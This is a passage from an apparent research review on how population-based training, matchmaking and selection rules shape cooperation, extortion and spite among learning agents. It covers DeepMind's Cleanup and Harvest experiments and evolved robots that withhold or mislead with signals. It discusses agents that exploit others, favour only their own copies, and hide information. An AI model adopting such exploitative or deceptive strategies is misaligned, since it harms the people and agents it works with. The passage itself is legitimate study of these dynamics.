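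Generous strategies beat unconditional defection once the population reached 3 players for groups of two, 5 for groups of three and 12 for groups of five. In groups of ten, they lost at every population size Chen and colleagues tested, from 10 to 1,000. Selection favoured extortion in groups of ten at all of these population sizes, even though a contribution was worth 7.5 points to a group of ten and only 1.5 to a pair.

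Chen and colleagues explain that an extortioner in a large group can exploit many players at once, while a generous player is exposed to many defectors. Similarly, in Schaffer's condition, harming others is more advantageous when the harm reaches several co-players. But Schaffer's effect disappears if the population grows while the group stays the same size, whereas extortion in groups of ten persisted in a population of 1,000.

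How much an extortioner demands also matters. Here, χ compares a player's gains with the average gains of its co-players. Chen and colleagues considered evolution by small changes among extortionate, generous and intermediate strategies in groups of n players. Generosity won if χ was below (n − 1)/(n − 2), and extortion won if it was above. For pairs there is no limit, so generosity always wins. The limit is 2 in groups of three, 1.33 in groups of five and 1.125 in groups of ten. In large groups, therefore, even a generous player who accepts only slightly larger losses than its co-players is vulnerable.

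### Winning matches and taking over populations

Trained agents can use far more of the history of a match than simple strategies, which are easier to analyse. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) compared 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including neural networks and other strategies that researchers had trained on the game. It used the Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, every player plays every other, and the process picks one player to copy with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a player chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the population.

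Knight and colleagues ran this process for every pair of strategies in populations of 2 to 14. The table ranks some of the strategies by how often a single player using one took over a population using another.

| Strategy | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 7 | N = 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 2nd | 43rd | 87th | 101st |
| Extortion, χ = 4 | 16th | 81st | 136th | 145th |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 43rd | 107th | 151st | 152nd |
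| Evolved FSM 16, trained for high total score | 31st | 11th | 1st | 1st |

In a population of two, the player that scores higher in their match is more likely to take over, so beating the opponent helps. Adding even a third player changes this greatly, because players with the same strategy can then meet each other. In a population of 14, the top strategy, starting from a single player, took over 21% of the time on average, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage. Like most of the best invaders, it generally cooperated until its opponent defected, and then retaliated.

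The strategies that best resisted invaders behaved differently, cooperating only with opponents that made the same opening moves. The human-designed Collective Strategy cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. It then cooperates only with opponents that have done the same, and defects against everyone else. Knight and colleagues also trained three new strategies to succeed in the Moran process, starting with half the population using the new strategy. Two of the three evolved similar "handshakes" without being instructed to. One of them cooperates twice, defects, and then cooperates only if its opponent has made the same moves. At N = 14, the two strategies that evolved handshakes ranked second and third at resisting invasion, behind Collective Strategy.

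Large populations can therefore favour strategies that cooperate with their own copies and take advantage of outsiders, not just strategies that cooperate with everyone. The measure of success seems to have mattered. Training for total payoff produced cooperative strategies without an obvious handshake, while training to take over a population produced two strategies that shut others out. The strategy without a handshake was smaller and had trained with random errors in play, which may have made a handshake less useful.

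Tournament results also depend on the measure of success. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) repeated a 176-strategy tournament 50,000 times. The 11 strategies with the highest scores had all been trained to maximise total payoff. The 15 strategies that won the most matches included unconditional defection and several extortion strategies, but none of the top 15 by score. The two measures also gave very different results in a larger tournament, with 204 strategies, that Knight, Harper and colleagues reported in 2024.

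| Strategy | Matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, trained for high score | 23% | 2.94 | 1st |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69th |
| Extortion, χ = 2 | 85% | 1.82 | 200th |
| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203rd |

A system that copied the agents with the most match wins would spread defection and extortion, while copying those with the most points would spread mostly cooperative strategies. The extortioner usually won its matches narrowly and with a low score, because both players defected in 65% of its rounds.

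High-scoring strategies still exploited some opponents. Knight and colleagues estimated each strategy's chance of cooperating after each possible outcome, then measured how close its behaviour was to extortion. The top scorers cooperated with one another but behaved much like extortioners towards many weaker opponents, so selection for points favoured strategies that could tell which opponents they could exploit.

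The trained strategies had practised against many of the tournament's other entrants, which probably exaggerates their advantage. Changing the rules can also change which strategies do well. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) analysed 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. The evidence that extortion does badly in populations is stronger because it comes from both mathematical analysis and several sets of simulations.

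### How far does this apply to population-based training?

The theory adds little about two-player zero-sum games such as StarCraft and Go, in which harming the opponent is already the goal. An agent's lead over its opponent is always twice its own score, so scoring by margin rewards the same behaviour as scoring by points. An agent also can't give up some of its own score to harm its opponent, because whatever one player loses the other gains. Small populations may still cause other problems in these games, such as a lack of varied opponents.

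Even in social dilemmas, population-based training differs from these models. The Moran process copies players in proportion to their payoffs, so a slightly better player has only slightly more descendants. When a system replaces the bottom 20% of agents with copies of the top 20%, the size of the payoff differences within each group has no effect. The models also usually assume a well-mixed population, and restricting who meets or copies whom can change the outcome.

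The biggest difference from the models is that agents in population-based training learn between rounds of copying, whereas a strategy in the models changes only by copying or random mutation. If an agent's reward is its own points, gradient learning discourages an act that loses the agent 1 point and brings nothing in return, even in a population of four where selection favours it. More training between rounds of copying gives learning more time to remove such behaviour. Opponents also learn, and one facing an extortioner may learn to cooperate with it, since that is its best reply.

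Learning and selection can favour the same behaviour if agents inherit their rewards, as they did in Capture the Flag. If a similar system trained a small population on a social dilemma, selection could spread a reward for harming others, and gradient learning would then make the agents better at harming them.

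## When does it matter who meets whom and who copies whom?

In a social dilemma, who meets whom matters when it brings cooperators together more often than chance would. Who copies whom matters because it determines where new cooperators appear, and so whom they play with. In the standard models, playing only with neighbours does not protect cooperators if agents can copy anyone in the population.

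The donation game, in which a donor gives up c so that another agent gains b, shows why cooperators need protection. In a large well-mixed population where a fraction x of agents donate, every agent meets a donor with probability x. Donors earn bx − c on average and non-donors earn bx, so copying high scorers eliminates donation.

### How much assortment is enough?

Assortment is the tendency of agents with similar strategies to meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose that each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A donor then meets a donor with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a non-donor does so with probability (1 − r)x. The difference is r, which is worth rb points to donors, so they earn more than non-donors when

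rb > c.

This is a form of Hamilton's rule from biology, in which r measures how closely the helper and the recipient are related. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors need r above 1/3. The table shows the payoffs when half the population donates.

| r | Donor's chance of meeting a donor | Non-donor's chance of meeting a donor | Donor's payoff | Non-donor's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
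| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Self-play also produces assortment, because an agent and its copy use the same strategy. If each agent played half its games against its copy and the rest against random opponents, r would be 0.5, and copying agents based on their points would spread donation. Gradient learning would still push agents away from donating.

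When agents in a population play each other, assortment can arise either because the matchmaker pairs agents according to how they behave or because copies stay close to the agents they came from.

### Games on a network

Evolutionary graph theory studies the effect of copies staying close to the agents they came from. It places one agent at each point of a network, and each agent plays only its neighbours, the agents linked to it. There are two standard rules for copying. Under death-birth updating, a random agent dies and a copy of one of its neighbours replaces it, with each neighbour's chance proportional to its fitness. Under birth-death updating, an agent is chosen from the whole population with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* that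 death-birth updating also describes social learning, in which an agent decides to change its strategy and tends to adopt that of a successful neighbour.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied a donation game in which a donor pays c for each of its k neighbours to receive b. They count selection as favouring donation if a single donor takes over a population of N agents with a probability above 1/N, the chance for a strategy that makes no difference to fitness. They assume a large population and weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who gets copied. Under death-birth updating, selection then favours donation if

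b/c > k.

Suppose a donation gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the donor. Under death-birth updating, selection favours donation when each agent has two neighbours and opposes it when each has four. Under birth-death updating, selection never favours donation.

The rule works because copies appear next to their originals, so donors form clusters. On a ring, for example, where each agent has two neighbours, the descendants of a single donor always form one unbroken block.

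| Agent | Its neighbours | Its payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor inside the block | Two donors | 4 |
| Donor at the edge of the block | One donor, one non-donor | 1 |
| Non-donor next to the block | One donor, one non-donor | 3 |
| Non-donor further away | Two non-donors | 0 |

Under death-birth updating, the edge of the block moves only if one of the two agents beside it dies. If the donor at the edge dies, a donor with 4 points and a non-donor with 3 compete to replace it. If the non-donor next to the block dies, a donor with 1 point and a non-donor with 0 compete to replace it. The donor has one more point in both cases, so the block tends to grow. Under birth-death updating, the edge moves only when one of the two agents beside it copies itself onto the other. The donor there has 1 point and the non-donor has 3, so the block tends to shrink. Donors inside the block have 4 points, but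 their copies only replace other donors.

On networks with more links, a donor competing for an empty place has, on average, one more donor among its other neighbours than its non-donor rival. The donor gains b from that extra neighbour and loses ck by donating to its own k neighbours. Its advantage is therefore b − ck, which is +1 for two neighbours and −1 for four.

Ohtsuki and colleagues relied on an approximation, which they checked with simulations. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the rule for large networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours, again under weak selection. For a population of N, the exact threshold for b/c is

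k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

In a population of 30, the threshold is 2.15 with two neighbours, 5.1 with four and 28 with ten. With 15 or more neighbours, no benefit is large enough.

The starting positions of donors can matter too. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, proved that birth-death updating never favours donation, wherever the donors start. Under death-birth updating, a second donor lowers the threshold if it starts next to the first, but scattering several donors far apart can raise it. The effect is largest in small populations.

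Allen and colleagues found the exact threshold for any network, including those where some agents have more neighbours than others. Let t_n be the average time since the agents at the two ends of a random walk of n steps last had a common ancestor. Agents with a recent common ancestor probably share a strategy. The threshold is

t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

An agent's rivals for an empty place are two steps away, and the rivals' neighbours are three steps away. So t₃ − t₁ measures how much more closely an agent is related to its own neighbours than to its rivals' neighbours.

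Allen and colleagues applied this to 1.3 million random networks and found that selection could favour donation in 71% of them, though the ratio required was always above the average number of neighbours. In others, selection could favour accepting a loss to harm someone instead. If everyone is linked to everyone else, Allen and colleagues' condition for harm to spread is the same as Schaffer's.

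Donation spreads most easily when each agent interacts far more with one partner than with anyone else, and the threshold can then be close to 1. A star, in which all the other agents interact only with a central one, never favours donation, but joining two large stars at their centres lowers the threshold to 2.5. A system that trained many agents against a single main agent would resemble a star.

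### Playing some agents and copying others

In these networks, agents play and copy the same neighbours, but a training system can choose opponents by one rule and agents to copy by another. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave each agent h partners to play and g agents it could copy, with l agents belonging to both groups. Under death-birth updating, with weak selection and a population much larger than h or g, selection favours donation if

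b/c > hg/l.

The argument about competing for an empty place gives the same formula. The probability that a neighbour it can copy is a donor is higher by 1/(g − 1) for a donor than for a non-donor, but there is no such difference for partners it cannot copy. Apart from the empty place, a competitor has on average l(g − 1)/g neighbours that it both plays and copies. A donor therefore plays l/g more donors than its rival does, which adds bl/g to its payoff, while donating subtracts ch. The donor has the higher payoff when b/c exceeds hg/l. If h, g and l all equal k, this is the original rule.

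| Agents it plays | Agents it can copy | Agents in both groups | Threshold for b/c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | None |

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours donation only in the first row. Letting each agent copy two more agents, without changing whom it plays, reverses the result.

The result depends on the game. In the snowdrift game, both players benefit if either cooperates, and they share the work if both do. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco found that cooperators in this game can have an advantage even if no agent plays against the agents it copies. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* reports another exception, in simulations of games where group members contribute to a common fund. Cooperation fell when agents could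 copy others further away, but in some cases it partly recovered as the range widened further.

### What if agents can copy anyone?

In standard population-based training (PBT), a weak agent can copy a strong one from anywhere in the population. The formula for separate networks doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when each agent can copy a small part of the population. Allen and colleagues give an exact condition that covers it. If every agent can copy every other, any two agents are equally related on average. A donor's partners are then no more likely to be donors than a non-donor's are, however the designer arranges the links between players, so no ratio of b to c makes selection favour donation.

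For example, suppose the agents play in fixed pairs. In pairs of donors, each agent scores 2, and in pairs of non-donors, each scores 0. If a non-donor copies a donor, it starts donating but keeps its non-donor partner, so it scores −1 and its partner scores 3. That is now the highest score in the population, so the next agent to copy a top scorer may well stop donating.

Local matchmaking alone therefore may not protect cooperators in PBT. This is an inference from theoretical models that, unlike PBT, assume weak selection and no learning. An experimenter could test it by training four sets of populations on the same social dilemma, one for each combination of playing neighbours or anyone and copying neighbours or anyone. Copying would follow a rule similar to death-birth updating. If the theory applies to PBT, cooperation should last longest where both playing and copying are local. Repeating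 the experiment without gradient learning would help separate the effects of copying and learning.

### Islands with rare migration

Another design divides the population into islands, where agents play and copy mostly within their own island. Allen and colleagues worked out the death-birth threshold for n islands of equal size when links between islands are very weak:

(N − 2)(N − n)/(Nn − 2N + 2n).

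The table applies this to a population of 40.

| Islands | Agents on each | Threshold for b/c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 361 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |

Splitting the population in two is thus almost useless, while many small islands help a great deal.

However, these thresholds depend on how strategies travel between islands. In the model, agents that copy from another island tend to copy high scorers, so islands full of donors spread their strategy more often than islands full of non-donors. Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) studied islands whose success has no direct effect on how many migrants they send out (*Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*). They found that selection did not favour donation in any arrangement of islands they examined, including rings, stars and lattices.

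Suppose, for example, that there are two islands of ten agents each, with nine donors on one and one donor on the other. Each agent plays every other agent on its island, then leaves a number of copies equal to its average payoff plus 1. As before, b = 3 and c = 1.

| Island | Donors before | Copies of donors | Copies of non-donors | Donors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly donors | 90% | 24 | 4 | 86% |
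| Mostly non-donors | 10% | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Both together | 50% | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The proportion of donors falls on both islands but rises overall, because the island with more donors produces more copies. If each island instead had to supply half of the next generation, the overall proportion would fall to 43%.

Dividing a population into islands can even make it easier for harmful strategies to spread. The formula from Moawad and colleagues implies that, in the model they used, Schaffer's condition depends on the size of an island instead of the whole population. Dividing 40 agents into islands of five would lower the harm a strategy must do to others in order to spread from 39 times its own loss to 4 times.

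*Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) reports a similar contrast for groups that contribute to a common fund. With uniform migration between groups, the condition for cooperation was the same as in a well-mixed population. At low migration rates, making migration more sensitive to payoffs helped cooperators, though in very large groups selection opposed cooperation even when the benefits were high.

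For PBT, this suggests choosing which island to copy from based on its average score, instead of exchanging agents on a fixed schedule. An experiment could compare the two methods at the same number of exchanges.

### Matching agents by rating

A matchmaker can also create assortment by pairing agents with similar ratings. In a zero-sum game this groups agents by skill, but in a social dilemma it may unintentionally group them by selfishness. The calculations below explore this idea using the donation game and are not experimental results.

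Suppose Elo ratings are based on which player scores more in each game. A non-donor beats every donor it meets, and two agents of the same type tie. Non-donors' ratings rise and donors' ratings fall until the two types seldom meet. Donors then play mostly each other and earn close to 2 points a game, while non-donors earn close to 0.

Assortment depends on the gap in ratings. Suppose a two-player system chose opponents with the bell curve from Capture the Flag, and half its agents were donors. If a non-donor's predicted chance of beating a donor were five in six, donors would meet donors in 88% of their games and non-donors would meet donors in 12%, so r would be 0.76. If the predicted chance were two in three, r would be 0.24, which is too low for donors to do better than non-donors when b = 3 and c = 1. In games that also require skill, the gap may stay small because a skilful donor can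 have the same rating as a clumsy non-donor.

Strong assortment helps donors only if the system copies agents by points. If it copies them by rating, as in Capture the Flag, non-donors spread because they have the highest ratings, even though they earn almost nothing. A copy of a donor must also inherit the donor's low rating. Otherwise, a non-donor that copies a donor keeps its high rating, the matchmaker still pairs it with non-donors, and it loses a point in every game until its rating falls.

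Ratings also take time to reflect a change in behaviour. A donor that learns to stop donating earns 3 points instead of 2 from the donors around it until its rating rises enough to move it away from them.

Pairing agents by average points is less reliable than pairing them by wins. Suppose half the agents donate and everyone plays ten games against random partners. Donors average 0.5 points and non-donors average 1.5. The matchmaker can now separate the two types, so donors start earning 2 points a game and non-donors 0. After five more games, both types average 1 point. The matchmaker then starts mixing them again, which lets non-donors pull ahead. Donors might gain a lasting lead if their average rose clearly above that of non-donors before much mixing took place, because the matchmaker would then keep pairing donors with each other.

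### Small changes to the copying rule

A slight change in the copying rule can reverse the outcome, even when the game and the network stay the same. The table shows what happens to a block of donors on a ring when b = 3 and c = 1. The first three results come from Ohtsuki and colleagues, and the other two follow from the payoffs on the ring.

| Copying rule | Block of donors |
| --- | --- |
| A random agent adopts a neighbour's strategy, with higher scorers more likely to be its model (death-birth) | Tends to grow |
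| The same, except that the agent may also keep its own strategy | Tends to shrink |
| A high scorer copies itself onto a random neighbour (birth-death) | Tends to shrink |
| A random agent compares itself with one neighbour and copies it if it scored more | Shrinks |
| A random agent copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours | Stays the same |

If agents can also keep their own strategy, the threshold rises from k to k + 2, or from 2 to 4 on a ring. The rule that compares two agents resembles the pairwise test that Jaderberg and colleagues tried for PBT. Restricting that rule to neighbours would not protect donors on the ring, because a strategy can change only when a donor with 1 point is compared with a non-donor with 3.

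Mixing copying rules also changes the threshold. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier result by Zukewich and colleagues for a process that uses death-birth updating for a fraction δ of its steps and birth-death updating for the rest. If every agent has k neighbours, selection favours donation when b/c exceeds k/δ. On a ring, where k = 2, with b = 3 and c = 1, selection therefore favours donation only if more than two-thirds of the steps use death-birth updating.

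The copying rule can matter even for a strategy that has no effect on scores. On a star network of seven agents, such a strategy starting at the centre has a 1 in 2 chance of taking over under death-birth updating, but only 1 in 37 under birth-death updating, according to formulas from Brewster and colleagues. If each step is equally likely to follow either rule, the chance is 1 in 7. An agent's position in the network can therefore help its strategy spread even if it plays no better than the others.

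The star increases an always-better strategy's chance of taking over under birth-death updating and reduces it under death-birth updating. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, used a model that shifts gradually from the first rule to the second as the agents' natural death rate rises. In large populations of N agents, the star reduces the chance of takeover once the death rate exceeds 1/√N. This threshold is 0.1 for 100 agents and 0.01 for 10,000, so a small amount of random replacement can reverse the star's effect.

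## What happened when experimenters changed the matchmaking and the unit of selection?

In most experiments, agents cooperated more when similar agents met each other more often, or when the system selected for a group's success instead of an individual's. In experiments with simulated robots, either change alone stopped agents from hiding useful information from each other. The unit of selection is whatever a system scores and copies, such as an agent, a group or one part of an agent.

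The closest test for population-based training (PBT) comes from DeepMind. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, trained populations of 50 agents on two social dilemmas and varied both the matchmaking and the unit of selection. (They are a different team from the one that attacked KataGo.)

### Two dilemmas about apples

Five agents play at a time for 1,000 steps on a grid, and each agent sees only the area around it. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects.

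In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each game starts above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns no points, and whoever is in the field gets the resulting apples.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster where there are more apples nearby, and nothing grows back in a patch that agents have stripped bare. Each agent gains in the short run by picking everything it can reach, but the group collects more over the whole game if everyone leaves some apples unpicked so that more can grow.

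Agents in both games can also tag each other. The tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50, so agents can use tagging to punish free-riders or simply to harm rivals. By Schaffer's condition, selection in a population of 50 favours tagging by only about 0.02 points, which is too small to matter much unless tagging also changes how others behave.

### Rewards that evolve

Some of the agents had a second source of reward. A small neural network, the reward network, took in the recent points of all five players and produced an extra reward:

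total reward = own points + vᵀσ(Wᵀf + b).

Here f lists the players' recent points, with the agent's own first, and σ replaces negative numbers with 0. The 14 numbers in W, b and v evolve. Depending on their values, an agent might earn extra reward when others collect apples, or when others collect none.

The players rarely collect apples at the same moment, so the network uses a running total of each player's points. At every step, the total shrinks by 2.5% before any new points are added, so an apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps.

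As in Capture the Flag, gradient learning trains the policy and only selection changes the rewards. When an agent copies another's network, each parameter may go up or down by 0.1. These changes can flip a reward's sign, which was not possible in Capture the Flag, so selection could produce either generosity or spite.

The extra reward doesn't count towards fitness, which is an average of the points from roughly the last thousand games. An agent that receives a large extra reward but collects few apples therefore has low fitness.

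### Changing who plays and what is scored

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of matchmaking. Random matchmaking drew five agents from the population with equal probability. Assortative matchmaking ranked the agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. The researchers measured cooperation in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game, and in Harvest by how far the agent's score had fallen below the players' average.

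The experimenters also compared three arrangements of reward networks. In the first, agents had no reward network. In the second, each agent had its own, which spread according to that agent's points. In the third, reward networks formed a separate population. The system drew one network for each game, gave it to all five players, and scored it by their combined points, while the players' policies still spread according to individual points.

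| Reward network | Matchmaking | Total points in Cleanup | Total points in Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's own points | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent, selected on the agent's own points | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| One shared by all five, selected on their total | Random | Very high | Very high |

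Plain population-based training (PBT) failed in both games. In Cleanup, the agents ended up with almost no apples. In Harvest, they scored 400 points, which is what a group gets if everyone picks as fast as possible.

Giving each agent its own reward network hardly helped when matchmaking was random, because the networks evolved to be selfish. An agent that gets extra reward when other players collect apples will spend time cleaning. This helps four randomly chosen players but lowers the agent's own score, so selection removes its reward network.

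Assortative matchmaking alone also failed, probably because gradient learning removed cooperation before selection could spread it. Without a reward network, an agent that cleans can collect more points by staying in the field, whoever its partners are. Once no agent cleans, ranking agents by cleaning cannot distinguish them. A reward network avoids this problem because gradient learning cannot change the network.

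Combining assortative matchmaking with individual reward networks worked very well, even though agents could copy others from anywhere in the population. In the theoretical models, playing with fixed neighbours doesn't protect cooperators if copying is unrestricted, because a new cooperator may have defectors as neighbours. Wang and colleagues' matchmaker sorted agents by their latest behaviour, so an agent that began to cooperate soon met other cooperators.

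Giving all five players the same reward network worked as well as assortative matchmaking and did not require identifying cooperators. It also matched an earlier system in which researchers had designed the agents' dislike of inequality by hand. Because the players share a network, one that produces selfish behavior cannot benefit from cooperative players who have a different network.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this success came from sharing a reward network and how much from scoring the group. The two are closely linked, since the average score of five players who share a network is a fifth of their total. A useful control would give each agent its own reward network but select it on the group's total.

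The policies in this arrangement still competed on individual points, which should have favoured free-riders. Cooperation survived anyway, presumably because each copied policy kept learning from a reward that encouraged cooperation. Learning works against cooperation in plain PBT, but here it seems to have counteracted the selection for free-riding.

### What kind of cooperation evolved?

The two games produced different reward networks. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in the final layer shrank almost to zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a simple reward for other players' gains was enough. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others picked too many apples.

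The total also doesn't show how the apples were divided. Players in Harvest collected quite equal amounts under the best shared networks, but the division in Cleanup was less equal even when the total was high. A group in which all five agents collect 40 apples has the same total as one in which four collect 50 each and the fifth only cleans. Selecting on the total therefore doesn't prevent some agents from exploiting another's work.

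Agents in Harvest tagged each other more often when they had individual reward networks, and also when the shared network used each player's forecast of its future points instead of its recent points. The forecast version scored better than plain PBT but worse than the version based on recent points. It was also less stable, probably because it was of little use until the forecasts became accurate.

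Both successful methods relied on information that agents could not fake. Every reward network received the exact points of all five players, and the matchmaker measured cooperation directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely have such information about rewards, and suggest that later work add noise or even deception.

The measures of cooperation could easily be misleading. In Harvest, a low score can mean that an agent left apples for others, but also that it was clumsy or that another agent tagged it. In Cleanup, an agent that remembered earlier games could clean in one game to get cooperative partners and then take advantage of them in the next.

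### Robots that can signal

In a series of experiments, evolving robots could control what others could find out. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. The arena held a food source and a poison source that both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath each one. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

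Each robot could also switch on a blue light that others could see. Using the light did not itself reduce a robot's fitness, but attracting others to the food did, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once and robots sometimes pushed each other away.

A small neural network controlled each robot, and a 240-bit genome encoded the network's weights. Unlike agents in PBT, the robots did not learn during their lives. After ten one-minute trials, the system selected a fifth of the 1,000 robots, recombined and mutated their genomes, and formed 100 new colonies. Each experiment ran for 500 generations. Evolved controllers also produced the same behaviour in real robots.

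Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of ten identical robots with colonies of ten unrelated ones. They also compared selecting the 200 best individuals with selecting every robot from the 20 best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

| Members of a colony | System selects the best colonies | System selects the best individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | Helpful signals | Helpful signals |
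| Unrelated | Helpful signals | Misleading or withheld signals |

As a control, the experimenters repeated all four conditions with the robots' blue lights disabled. According to Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, working lights raised average performance by 7% to 17% in the three conditions with helpful signals. Among unrelated robots selected as individuals, they lowered it by 4.7%.

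So either change was enough to make signals helpful. Robots in a colony of clones share a genome, so a robot that directs others to the food helps copies of its own genome. When the system selects whole colonies, a robot that keeps others from the food makes its own colony less likely to reproduce.

However, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst of all when the lights were disabled. This is probably because every member of a successful colony was equally likely to reproduce, including those that had contributed little.

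Helpful signals also took two forms. Some populations lit up at the food and approached blue light, while others lit up at the poison and avoided it. When the system selected colonies of clones, 12 populations mostly signalled food and 8 signalled poison. The share of time at the food, minus the share at the poison, averaged 43% for the populations that signalled food and 33% for those that signalled poison. No population in this condition switched between the two forms during the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have made communication worse.

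### Were the robots lying or keeping quiet?

When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, they tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this signalling deceptive.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at how this suppression arose. They first made every robot switch its light on at random half of the time. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, and their lights gave away its location. Within about nine generations, robots had evolved to approach blue light, although none had evolved to signal.

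To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by brightness. If p₁ is the proportion of the time that the food lies in the brightest quarter, p₂ the proportion in the second brightest and so on, the information is

I = 1 − H / ln 4, where H = −Σ p_q ln p_q.

This is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank. For example, I is 0.12 if the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

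When the robots could evolve control of their lights, the information at first rose in the same way, reaching 0.12 in generation 16. It then fell sharply, because robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors. After generation 52, robots were consistently less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

But the information never disappeared. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half of the time. On average, robots had their lights on for 13% of the time they spent near the food. At that rate, if eight robots are feeding, about one light is on at any moment on average.

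Mitri and colleagues explain that selection for hiding information weakens as robots hide more of it. When the lights revealed less, robots responded to them less, so lighting up at the food attracted fewer competitors and did the signaller less harm. Mutation then kept some of the revealing behaviour in the population.

These robots are better described as withholding information than as lying. The light was still slightly useful, since the robots with the highest average performance were weakly attracted to it. The robots therefore probably do not meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which requires systematically producing false beliefs. They did exploit one another in a sense, because each robot hid its own light while using the light that others had failed to hide.

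The reason for the 4.7% loss is less clear. Mitri attributes it to the 2.3% of robots that responded very strongly to blue light, by approaching or avoiding it. These robots scored close to zero, while the best group averaged 0.29. But so few robots would lower the average by only about 2%, so something else probably contributed.

### How closely related must the robots be?

*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) tested three levels of relatedness between colonies of clones and colonies of strangers. It used groups of eight robots and always selected the best individuals. Relatedness here is the probability that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the one that sent it. A group of seven clones and one outsider has a relatedness of 0.75.

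They evolved 30 populations at each of the five levels. Signal reliability and performance both rose with relatedness (correlations of 0.58 and 0.64). Performance was no different at a relatedness of 0.75 than at 1, so most of the benefit did not require a group of identical robots. When the researchers made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a clear effect on performance. This supports the idea that relatedness helped by changing communication rather than by making selection more efficient.

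Unrelated robots did worse if they could see blue light than if they couldn't. Robots that couldn't see it gained nothing by hiding their lights, so the lights around the food remained more informative, although none of those robots could use them.

As relatedness rose, the robots' overall rate of signalling did not change significantly, but they signalled more often at the food and less often elsewhere. An experimenter who only counted signals would have missed that they had become more reliable. To detect withheld information, an experimenter needs to know what the signaller knew and what the receiver could have learned.

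Experiments on helping support the same conclusion. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) found that whether simulated foraging robots evolved altruism depended on how much it lowered the helper's fitness, how much it raised the recipients' fitness, and how closely the robots were related. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes a task with small tokens that one robot could push and large ones that needed several. Unrelated robots pushed the small tokens for themselves, while related robots cooperated on the large ones even though this lowered their own fitness.

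Pairing each agent with its own clone is close to what happens in self-play. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes populations of 100 robots in which every robot met either a random partner or a clone of itself. After 500 generations, robots with clones often helped their partners. Those with random partners helped less often than they would have by accident, so they had evolved to avoid helping. Self-play might therefore make agents look cooperative when they are only cooperating with copies of themselves.

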